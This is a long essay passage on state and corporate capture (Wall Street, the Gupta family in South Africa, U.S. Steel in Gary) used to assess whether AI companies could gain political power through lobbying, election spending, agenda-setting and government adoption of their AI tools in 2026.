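In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act despite the industry's opposition. The law created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the first federal agency whose main job was to protect people from abusive financial products. The crisis had put financial regulation on the front pages, and hundreds of progressive organizations formed a coalition to support reform. The industry failed to stop the bill, so it did not have the veto over public policy that Johnson thought it had in 2009. But the law did not follow his recommendation to break up the largest banks.

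Congress left much of the detail to regulators, and the banks had more people to lobby them than the reformers did. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who then headed Born's old commission, estimated that large institutions or corporations accounted for more than 90 percent of 475 meetings over five months. The reform coalition still existed but could not send people to every meeting. In a later post, Kwak wrote that leading Republicans in Congress planned to weaken many of the law's provisions, especially those that protected consumers and restricted banks.

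### Influence that no firm owned

Wall Street kept its influence through three administrations and into a fourth, whereas the Southern Pacific railroad lost its hold on California once its allies lost office. Influence that rests on a shared belief can survive an election because the winners often hold that belief too. In this respect, Wall Street came closer to full rule than the railroad did.

Finance captured, or nearly captured, several regulators at once, and Johnson's case for wider state capture is plausible for financial policy. But this did not amount to rule by a company, because nobody could use the influence to give orders. No bank could have told the Treasury what to do about schools or the army, and in 2009 the Obama administration passed a large economic stimulus and a law on equal pay while treating the banks gently.

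A belief that whatever helps the AI industry helps the country would have the same drawback for an AI firm that wanted to rule, because it would also benefit the firm's competitors. The firm would need an advantage of its own, such as personal ties to the officials in charge or a service that only it could supply. The banks' strongest leverage in 2008 was the damage their collapse would cause. This leverage won them money on easy terms, but it also left the government holding their shares and setting conditions on their executives' pay.

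## The Gupta family and the South African state

The Gupta family had a kind of influence over the South African state that no single American bank had over the US government before 2008. While Jacob Zuma was president, from 2009 to 2018, three Indian-born brothers, Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta, gained a say in who ran ministries and state companies, and those companies gave contracts to the brothers' businesses. The constitution stayed in force throughout. An inquiry led by the judge Raymond Zondo later spent four years on the affair and published its findings, so the evidence is much better than for most cases of state capture.

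The Guptas reached the government through President Zuma's family. Three of Zuma's children worked for companies then associated with the Guptas, according to DW's *How the Guptas 'captured' South Africa* (2016), and his son Duduzane was the brothers' business partner. A South African president appoints and dismisses ministers, ministers help choose the boards of state companies, and those boards control large contracts. A family with the president on its side therefore didn't have to win over each official separately. According to Daily Maverick (2022), Zondo concluded that the Guptas had identified Zuma early on as someone they could use.

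### Four days at the Treasury

The National Treasury was the main obstacle, because large state projects needed its approval. The Zondo Commission's *The Attempted Capture of the National Treasury* (2022) describes how finance ministers Pravin Gordhan and Nhlanhla Nene held out for about five years against both Zuma and the chair of South African Airways, among others. Polity (2022) reported that the deals they refused included new nuclear power stations and an Asian venture by the state arms maker. Both men told the commission that some of their cabinet colleagues became hostile.

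On October 23, 2015, Nene's deputy, Mcebisi Jonas, went to the Guptas' house in Saxonwold, a suburb of Johannesburg. TimesLIVE's *The day I turned down R600 million from the Guptas* (2016) gives his account. One of the brothers told him that the family had made 6 billion rand from the state and wanted to make it 8 billion, and that the Treasury was a stumbling block. He offered Jonas the post of finance minister in return for removing the Treasury's top civil servant and other senior staff. As Jonas walked to the door, the brother also offered him 600 million rand, then worth about $45 million.

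Jonas said he refused. According to the Mail & Guardian, he later testified that his host had also threatened to kill him and had said of Zuma that "the old man will do anything we tell him to do".

On December 9, Zuma dismissed Nene and replaced him with Des van Rooyen, a little-known member of parliament. The rand and bank shares fell sharply, and there was a public outcry. Four days later Zuma moved Van Rooyen to another ministry and brought Gordhan back. *State of Capture* (2016), a report by the Public Protector, a constitutional watchdog that investigates misconduct in government, placed Van Rooyen in the Saxonwold area at least seven times, including the day before Zuma announced his appointment.

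The Guptas and Duduzane Zuma denied Jonas's story, and Jonas was wrong about which brother had made the offer. He had named Ajay. According to Corruption Watch's *Zondo commission* (2018), Ajay replied in an affidavit that he had been at his company's offices and had cellphone records to prove it. Zondo concluded that Rajesh had made the offer and recommended that prosecutors pursue him.

The mistake weakens Jonas's evidence about who was in the room, but his warning to Nene supports his account of the offer. Jonas told Nene that Zuma was going to dismiss him, and six weeks later Zuma did. It is harder to show that the Guptas caused the dismissal, because Zuma had his own reason to want Nene gone. Nene was resisting the nuclear deal, which Zuma had discussed with selected ministers the day before the dismissal.

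### Coal and locomotives

The family's allies faced less resistance at the state companies. Eskom generates most of South Africa's electricity, largely from coal. In 2015 it refused to sign a new supply agreement with the mining company Glencore, which owned the Optimum coal mine. The Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, thought the refusal seemed designed to push the mine into financial distress. Tegeta, a company that the Guptas and Duduzane Zuma partly owned, then agreed to buy Optimum's parent company.

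On April 11, 2016, Tegeta told the sellers that it was 600 million rand short. At nine that evening, Eskom's tender committee held an urgent meeting and approved a prepayment of 659.6 million rand to Tegeta, its new supplier, supposedly for coal. Madonsela's financial analysis found that all of it went toward buying the mine. She also found that Eskom's board seemed to have been improperly appointed and that nobody had dealt with its members' conflicts of interest.

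The sums were larger at Transnet, which runs the freight railways and ports. In 2014 it ordered 1,064 locomotives, and the estimated cost rose from 38.6 billion to 54.5 billion rand. Zondo found that companies tied to a Gupta associate collected large kickbacks from a Chinese manufacturer. Transnet and Eskom still had boards, tender committees and written procurement rules, so on paper the contracts had gone through the usual steps.

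### Bain and the tax authority

The American consultancy Bain & Company weakened the South African Revenue Service (SARS) by advising it. Zuma made Tom Moyane head of SARS in 2014, and Moyane restructured it with Bain's help. Zondo, relying partly on planning documents, concluded that Moyane and Bain had "systemically and deliberately weakened" SARS through the restructuring, strategic appointments, dismissals and a culture of fear, according to DispatchLIVE (2022). Engineering News' *Bain hits back at scathing Zondo report* reports his view that SARS had been a world-class institution with no need of consultants. It became a target because it could investigate tax evasion. More than 2,000 skilled managers and investigators left under Moyane, by Daily Maverick's count, so SARS kept its formal authority to audit anyone but lost many of the people who knew how to do it.

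Bain called its work a "serious failure" in a statement on its website (Bain & Company, 2018). It later said it was deeply sorry but had neither a motive to damage SARS nor any intention of doing so, according to Moonstone's *How Zuma and Moyane exerted a ‘Bainful’ influence on Sars*. It also complained that Zondo had mischaracterized its work. Bain's intent matters for deciding whether it knowingly helped capture the state or was used by those who did. If Bain is telling the truth, a consultancy can unwittingly help disable a state agency when the person who hired it intends that result.

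### How the capture came to light

In March 2016, Jonas publicly confirmed the Guptas' offer after newspapers reported it. A group of Dominican priests and the leader of the opposition complained to Madonsela. The justice department gave her 1.5 million rand for the investigation, and paid it late. Jonas said the Guptas had offered him 400 times that amount. Madonsela could examine only some of the contracts, and she worded most of her conclusions cautiously.

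Her most effective step was to order Zuma to appoint a commission headed by a judge whom the chief justice alone would choose. She wanted a full judicial inquiry, but the constitution gives the president the power to appoint one, and Zuma was a suspect. He went to court to block her report, then gave up, and three High Court judges ordered its release on November 2, 2016, according to Polity's *State Capture report* (2016). He spent another year resisting the order to appoint a commission, until the High Court ruled against him.

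Zuma continued to use his powers after publication. In March 2017 he dismissed Gordhan and Jonas, and protesters filled the streets. From the middle of that year, journalists at Daily Maverick and the investigative group amaBhungane published stories based on a huge cache of leaked emails from the Guptas' businesses, which recorded the family's dealings with officials and suppliers. Judith February (2019), in *State capture*, praises the South African media for pursuing the story doggedly over a decade.

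Private companies also put pressure on the family. South African banks closed the accounts of Gupta businesses. The cabinet intervened on the family's behalf, which Madonsela called "extraordinary and unprecedented", but the banks did not reverse their decision.

Zuma's own party removed him. In December 2017 the African National Congress (ANC) chose Cyril Ramaphosa as its leader over Zuma's preferred candidate. Zuma resigned as president in February 2018, facing a vote of no confidence in parliament. The courts and the press had made him a liability to the party, but neither could dismiss him, and the next general election was more than a year away.

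Corruption Watch's *Zondo commission final report* (2022) recounts that Zondo gave Nene and Gordhan most of the credit for saving the Treasury. He also called the outcome "almost a miracle", according to Daily Maverick's *‘Almost a miracle’ Treasury wasn’t captured, says Chief Justice*. That seems right, since Zuma could dismiss either minister whenever he liked and eventually dismissed both. If the markets had reacted more calmly in December 2015, Van Rooyen might have stayed on as finance minister.

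### Few convictions

Zondo delivered his report in parts between January and June 2022. Punishment has been slow. The Constitutional Court jailed Zuma in 2021, but for contempt, after he defied its order to testify before the commission. His corruption trial concerns an older arms deal, not the Guptas, and is now due in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Zuma drops latest appeals, set to face long-delayed arms deal corruption trial*).

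South Africa tried and failed to extradite the brothers from the United Arab Emirates (Dolley, 2026, *SA’s Gupta extradition flop now dulls UAE’s shiny approach*). None of them has stood trial in South Africa. Prosecutors have also struggled with cases against lower-level figures. In one, a company called Nulane received 24.9 million rand for a study and allegedly paid the accounting firm Deloitte 1.5 million rand to do it. The case collapsed, an appeal court revived it in 2025, and the accused were back in court in October 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Nulane corruption case revived*).

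That same month, a court convicted two directors and three companies, including Tegeta, of fraud and money laundering. Bega (2026) reported in *Gupta-linked mine executives convicted of over R107.5m rehabilitation funds* that the defendants had taken 107.5 million rand from trusts meant to repair the land around Optimum and another coal mine. Madonsela had warned about the handling of these funds ten years earlier. The judge has postponed sentencing to 2027.

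The state has done better at getting money back. In November 2026 a minister announced that the state had recovered 17.2 billion rand in cases related to state capture (Nemakonde, 2026, *R17.2 billion recovered in state capture-related cases*). But the independent agency against procurement corruption that Zondo recommended still did not exist in August 2026 (Grange, 2026, *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report*). South Africa removed the people who had captured the state much faster than it punished them or fixed the weaknesses they had exploited.

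### One politician and no product

It is unclear whether the Guptas were in charge even at their peak. *Betrayal of the Promise*, an academic report published in 2017, describes a "silent coup" that pushed the ANC aside as the main force for change in society, but it also warns against underestimating Zuma. The commission's account of the Treasury supports that warning, because it names Zuma, the energy minister and the chair of the state airline as the people who pressed for the bad deals. Jonas's host boasted that the president took the family's orders, but he was trying to recruit Jonas, a deputy minister, and had reason to exaggerate. The family clearly influenced appointments and contracts. This was state capture, but Zuma was at least an equal partner, and the family was far from having the final say over the country.

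The family also had only one of the three levers in the thesis about AI firms. It could influence officials, but it sold nothing the public depended on. Its coal was the closest thing to an essential service, but Glencore had run the same mines before. When the banks closed the family's accounts, the Guptas had to ask the cabinet for help because they had nothing to withhold in retaliation.

The Guptas' influence therefore ended with Zuma's. Ramaphosa owed them nothing, and when their mines entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018, Eskom could look for coal elsewhere. If the tax agency had run on one company's AI, a new president could not have dropped that company so quickly.

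## How firms keep questions off the agenda, from U.S. Steel in Gary to AI legislation

The Guptas had to ask for what they wanted, and some of the people they asked later testified against them. A company that officials already fear may never have to ask, because nobody proposes the rule that would hurt it. The company then doesn't need to win a vote or pay a bribe that an inquiry could later find. Political scientists have argued since the early 1960s about how to study this kind of influence. Their best-known case is U.S. Steel in Gary, Indiana, a city that passed a clean-air law thirteen years after a neighboring city did.

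### Three faces of power

In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied power by looking at who got their way in open decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. He found that different people prevailed on different subjects.

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) objected that studies like Dahl's overlook disputes that never reach a decision. Powerful groups can confine politics to "safe" questions by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. When they stop a grievance or proposal before anyone has to decide on it, the result is a non-decision.

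Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they have no grievance. Scholars call these the three faces of power. A company that gets a safety bill voted down uses the first. It uses the second if legislators never write the bill because they expect the company to retaliate, and the third if it convinces people that they are better off without such a law.

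Bachrach and Baratz set a strict test for power, which they illustrated with an armed sentry who orders strangers to halt. The sentry has power over a stranger only if the stranger wants to keep walking but stops because he fears being shot. If the stranger is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, his obedience is no evidence of power, because he would have stopped for an unarmed sentry too. If the stranger ignores the order and the sentry kills him, the sentry has used force but has failed to make him obey.

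By this test, a company has power over a city council only if the council wants something different but gives in because it fears losing something it values more. If the council is silent because it agrees with the company, its silence is not evidence of that power.

### Clean air in Gary

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compared Gary with neighboring East Chicago, Indiana. Both were steel towns with filthy air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. East Chicago had several large employers, while Gary depended on U.S. Steel, which had built the mill and the city.

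Crenson found little sign that U.S. Steel had fought a clean-air law in Gary, and for years its executives mostly stayed out of the matter. Local leaders did not press the issue because they expected the company to object, and when they finally wrote a law, they took the company's likely reaction into account. Drawing on interviews with leaders in 51 American cities, Crenson also found that air pollution was less likely to become a political issue where those leaders thought industry was powerful.

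A calculation with invented numbers shows why a single employer's reputation can matter so much. Suppose clean air is worth 4 to a city, and its council sees a 5 percent chance that a strict law would drive a steel company away, even though no company has made a threat. If the city has only one such company, the loss might be 100. The expected loss from the law is then 5, which is more than the clean air is worth, so the council drops it. If the city has four companies and would lose only one, the loss is 25 and the expected loss is 1.25, so the council passes the law.

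The council's fear might also be mistaken. Bachrach and Baratz noted that people sometimes give in to a demand that the other side never meant to enforce. Gary's mill was the largest integrated steel complex in the country, and U.S. Steel could not have moved it easily. But Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, thought the fear had some basis, because the cost of pollution controls often influenced decisions to close older mills. Some companies in the area explicitly threatened to move. *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”* (2018) quotes Weigand, who ran into the problem in his work. He said a company sometimes only had to call city hall and mention moving, and the pollution rules would go unenforced.

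Greer studied Gary's water, which he considered a worse problem than its air. Every day the mill's sewers emptied more than 600 million gallons of wastewater, containing about a ton of cyanide, into the Grand Calumet River and Lake Michigan. Yet water pollution was not an issue in local politics until Richard Hatcher ran for mayor in 1967. Hatcher promised a local law on it and won, but he did not pass one, even after he gained a majority on the city council.

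Greer counts a "tacit fear" of U.S. Steel among the reasons Gary did not act on water pollution, but he gives several others. Lake currents carried the pollution away from Gary's water supply and toward Chicago's. City officials knew little about the state of the river, and environmental campaigners cared more about the air. For three years the mayor did not control the board of health. Fear of the company is therefore a weaker explanation for Gary's inaction on water than for its long delay on air.

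The question remained unsettled even after it reached the agenda. In June 1971 the city's health commissioner, Herschel Bornstein, took a search warrant to the mill and collected water samples. The mill's superintendent called the search a "raid". State and federal authorities did nothing with the results, and Bornstein later resigned. The Justice Department won a criminal conviction against U.S. Steel in 1972, and the company had to pay a $5,000 fine.

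### How to study something that didn't happen

Critics of this research doubted that anyone could test it. Geoffrey Debnam, writing in 1975, and Nelson Polsby, in *Community Power and Political Theory*, objected that a researcher cannot observe a non-event. Every city fails to pass countless laws, and a researcher who picks one and blames a company may only reveal which laws he would have liked. Polsby also objected to claims that people do not know their own interests, because such claims let the researcher overrule anyone who disagrees with him. The people of Gary, for example, may have weighed dirty air against steel jobs and preferred the jobs.

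Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can detect a non-decision by looking for a complaint, even a private one, and for the threat, procedure or appointment that somebody else used to stop it. If nobody has a complaint, they thought, the researcher should presume that people consent.

Crenson offers another answer by comparing Gary with a similar city next door that passed a pollution law earlier. Lukes added that, other things being equal, people would rather not be poisoned, so it is reasonable to ask what kept Gary's residents quiet. But other things may not have been equal in Gary, because jobs were at stake. The comparison makes a good case that dependence on U.S. Steel delayed the law, but it covers only two cities and can't show how much of the delay came from fear and how much from a trade-off that residents would have accepted anyway.

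A claim that AI firms keep a question off the agenda should meet the same standard. It needs evidence that people want a decision, that an official or legislature is able to make one, and that fear of the firms or a procedure they influenced hindered it.

### Election money on both sides

AI companies openly use the first face of power. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, nearly 60 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

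Far more money has gone into elections. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, counted over $180 million from AI firms and individuals ahead of the 2026 midterms. The donors gave it to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. For comparison, Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, published months before Election Day, put midterm spending by corporations in all industries at $517 million.

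Both sides of the fight over AI regulation have money, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

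The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI and was running for Congress. Bores lost the June primary, in which Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that super PACs with money from OpenAI and Andreessen's firm aimed to punish lawmakers who pushed state AI rules.

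If the purpose was to scare other legislators, the result was ambiguous. The side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much and still lost, so money probably did not decide the race. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. A legislator could conclude that writing an AI law is dangerous, or that a candidate can support AI safety and still win.

Leading the Future copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. The crypto super PAC Fairshake built a huge fund, supported friendly candidates in both parties and punished hostile ones. Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. She thinks much of such groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. U.S. Steel's reputation worked in much the same way in Gary, except that a super PAC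 has to win some fights to keep its reputation.

The crypto industry lost several races in 2026. It spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. Fairshake's candidates won 86 of 93 races overall, including all 74 in which they were the favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Bachrach and Baratz had warned that this kind of record can be misleading, because a president who sends Congress only bills it already likes has no power over Congress, even if every bill passes.

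AI groups also retreated to safe races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Their ads took opposite partisan lines for different candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) quotes two such lines, both unrelated to AI. An ad in Utah praised a Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, while one in Texas called a Republican a "MAGA warrior".

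Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in November. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses for the crypto and AI industries in the first twelve competitive races with a result. Bachrach and Baratz's work explains why this matters for the industry's power, since a threat to campaign against a member of Congress is useless if the member expects the attack to win votes. After November, some candidates may welcome an AI company's opposition.

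### The fight over state laws

State legislatures have been the industry's main problem, because they can pass laws while Congress argues. Many AI companies therefore want preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

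Lawmakers then proposed milder forms of preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments "to avoid a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

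In October Anthropic's representatives quietly circulated the company's own draft bill on Capitol Hill, and Politico obtained and published it. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

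In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would have given no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would have had to consider how a ban would harm the developer, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model on the market. Evaluators could have certified themselves. The draft would also have overridden frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim praised its provisions on company security and on AI systems that escape their developers' control.

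Whoever writes the first draft of a bill decides which questions legislators argue about. A committee that started from Anthropic's text would have debated how a court should weigh evidence, and might never have asked whether regulators should be able to act without going to court. But this attempt to set the agenda failed once people could read the draft. Safety advocates attacked it, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

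### Eleven bills without a vote

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits.

This looks like a non-decision, and it meets part of the test. Many people wanted rules, members of Congress had written them, and the House could have voted on them. But the case lacks evidence that House leaders held the bills back because they feared AI companies or wanted to please them. Hichborn could name the committees that delayed reform bills in California in 1909 and count the days they held them, but nobody has yet produced a comparable account of these eleven bills.

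Party politics is a good alternative explanation. Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* in September that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year, and that Trump had no interest in hand-wringing about AI's risks. The industry may have influenced Trump's attitude. The Campaign Legal Center says AI companies gave millions to his inauguration and got influence over policy in return. But he might also favor fast AI development for his own reasons, so the gifts alone don't show that the companies changed his mind.

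Executives had also asked for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that their increasingly urgent warnings met "political intransigence" in Washington. Companies that controlled the agenda would presumably have gotten a vote on a bill they liked. But a public request for regulation is weak evidence of what a company wants, because the company may hope for a mild federal law that replaces stricter state ones. Bores accused OpenAI of hoping for such a law.

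The stalemate spared the companies new federal duties but left the state laws in force, which was the outcome Leading the Future had raised its money to prevent. While U.S. Steel had to worry about one city hall in Gary, an AI firm that wants to keep a question off the agenda in the United States has to do so in Congress and in fifty states.

### Research money and public opinion

Companies can try to influence what people believe about AI by paying for research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It argues that such money can improve a company's image, help it find sympathetic academics and affect which questions scientists choose to study. The last effect would be hard to detect because studies that nobody proposes, like laws that nobody proposes, leave little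 trace. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, since tobacco companies paid for research to cast doubt on a known danger, while several AI companies publicize the dangers of their own products.

If AI firms are trying to shape what the American public wants, they are doing it badly. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

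The third face of power might still affect which options people consider. Stan reports that one of the two networks wants light regulation and the other wants stronger safeguards. Neither aim involves slowing AI down. When rival companies pay for both sides of a debate, a proposal that would hurt all of them may have no rich supporters.

### Technology firms across the policy process

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, use a theory of policy change from the political scientist John Kingdon. He described three separate streams: problems that get attention, solutions that experts have prepared, and political shifts such as elections. Policy changes when somebody brings the three together, and a focusing event, such as a disaster, can create the opportunity to do so. Khanal and colleagues treat the launch of ChatGPT as such an event and add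 a technology stream, which large companies dominate. They conclude that these companies exert influence in every stream, mainly to serve their own interests.

American politics in 2026 fits the description. Executives warned about AI's dangers, Anthropic drafted a solution, super PACs tried to shape the politics, and the companies controlled the technology throughout. But taking part in every stream doesn't show that the companies directed them. Anthropic's draft got a hostile reception, and most of the super PACs' big bets lost. The theory is better at showing where companies seek influence than at measuring how much they get.

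*The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, a Columbia University discussion paper (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025), argues that AI adds a fourth face of power, which it calls pre-emptive power. An AI system predicts what is likely to happen, ranks the possibilities, prepares a response and sometimes carries it out before anyone has made a visible decision. For example, software may choose which patients to mark as high-risk for a doctor, or which cases to put at the top of an investigator's list.

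The paper proposes a concept but does not test it. Much of what it describes could count as the second face of power, since a case that never appears on an investigator's screen has ended in a non-decision. The speed and the absence of fear are new. Unlike Gary's officials, who knew what they were avoiding, an investigator may not know that the missing case exists. It is also unclear who holds this power. An agency that sets its own thresholds may control the software, but one that accepts the supplier's settings may not. Software does keep records, and a researcher with access to them could study this kind of non-decision more easily than Crenson could study Gary's.

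### Three bills and little patience

By the fall of 2026, AI executives had become a political liability in Washington. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports complaints about them from members of both parties. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said he could hardly imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said the public could not trust billionaires to keep it safe. One official accused Anthropic of "hiding the ball" because Amodei had met Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents that affected government websites. Anthropic says it told the White House and the agencies once it had finished its reviews.

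Politicians can easily complain, so the bills are better evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compared three pending proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
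| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. The June draft, the July bill and Anthropic's October text had all included preemption, so its disappearance is the clearest sign that AI companies do not control the agenda in Congress. The SAFE AI Act also covers the issue that neither super PAC network had championed. It would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

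These proposals could still fail. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. Companies that cannot keep a question off the agenda can still try to weaken or delay the answer, as banks did after the Dodd-Frank Act. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, a long time in an industry that moves this fast. U.S. Steel gained years in a similar way. In 1965 federal and state officials gave the company until the end of 1968 to act on its water pollution, then extended the deadline twice. When the second extension ran out in December 1970, the company asked for more time.

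## AI systems inside government offices

An AI firm that can't keep a question off Congress's agenda may still affect how officials answer it. Millions of government employees can now use commercial AI models to look things up, write drafts and sort cases. When they accept the results without checking, some real authority moves to the software, and perhaps to the company that built it. A firm could steer officials this way without bribing or threatening them.

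### One-dollar deals and what replaced them

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole US government, began offering agencies leading AI models at almost no cost. On August 6, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could each buy OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1. Six days later, GSA (2025) offered Anthropic's Claude at the same price to the executive branch, and to Congress and the courts if they approved. Google charged each agency 47 cents for a year of its Gemini models.

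By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI tools, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Many of those people may rarely use the tools. OpenAI counted just over a million users across federal, state and local government.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, warned that the real costs would come later. Once staff build their work around a product, switching means undoing months of habit. She said in a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account. Federal purchasing rules already caution against suppliers that win contracts by pricing below cost. Tillipman predicted that agencies would lose their bargaining power by the time the deals came up for renewal.

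| Supplier | First offer | Terms in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50 percent off usage for 27 months from October 2026 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40 percent off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended to February 28, 2027 |

The new terms are better than Tillipman's warning suggested. The GSA got OpenAI to drop any minimum order or spending commitment (GSA, 2026). Anthropic's new agreement has no minimum purchase either (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has extended its cheap offer twice (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). An agency that dislikes its supplier can stop using the product.

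But agencies now pay for each unit of text that a model processes, which makes the bill hard to predict, and a few heavy users can account for most of it. The supplier also sets the list price to which the discount applies. Even if an agency cancels its contract, employees might keep using AI tools. FedScoop cites a survey in which 27 percent of government professionals admitted using AI tools that their organization had not approved.

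The government has its own AI platform, USAi, which was free to agencies until GSA began charging for it in September 2026 (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). GSA's price list shows a platform fee plus the cost of usage, so USAi is no longer cheaper than Google's 47-cent offer.

### Military use

The Defense Department opened a portal called GenAI.mil in December 2025. It offered Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

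Before the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had tried the portal and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to a senior official cited in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Staff had also built 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks with several steps. The department plans to put the models on its secret and top-secret networks.

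These counts are rough. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure for a single week from another official at about the same time, but the portal can't have had more users in one week than it has ever had.

The portal is mostly for office work, while the Maven Smart System, from the data-analysis company Palantir, is closer to combat. Maven has more than 100,000 military users (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military once used to analyze data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A commander who distrusts Maven may therefore find that the older systems are gone, which makes it a better example of dependence than the portal, where an officer who distrusts Gemini can open ChatGPT instead.

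### Britain and Denmark

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that participants estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. A smaller trial at the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. British officials liked the tool before anyone could show how much it helped, and the kind of habits Tillipman describes begin in roughly this way.

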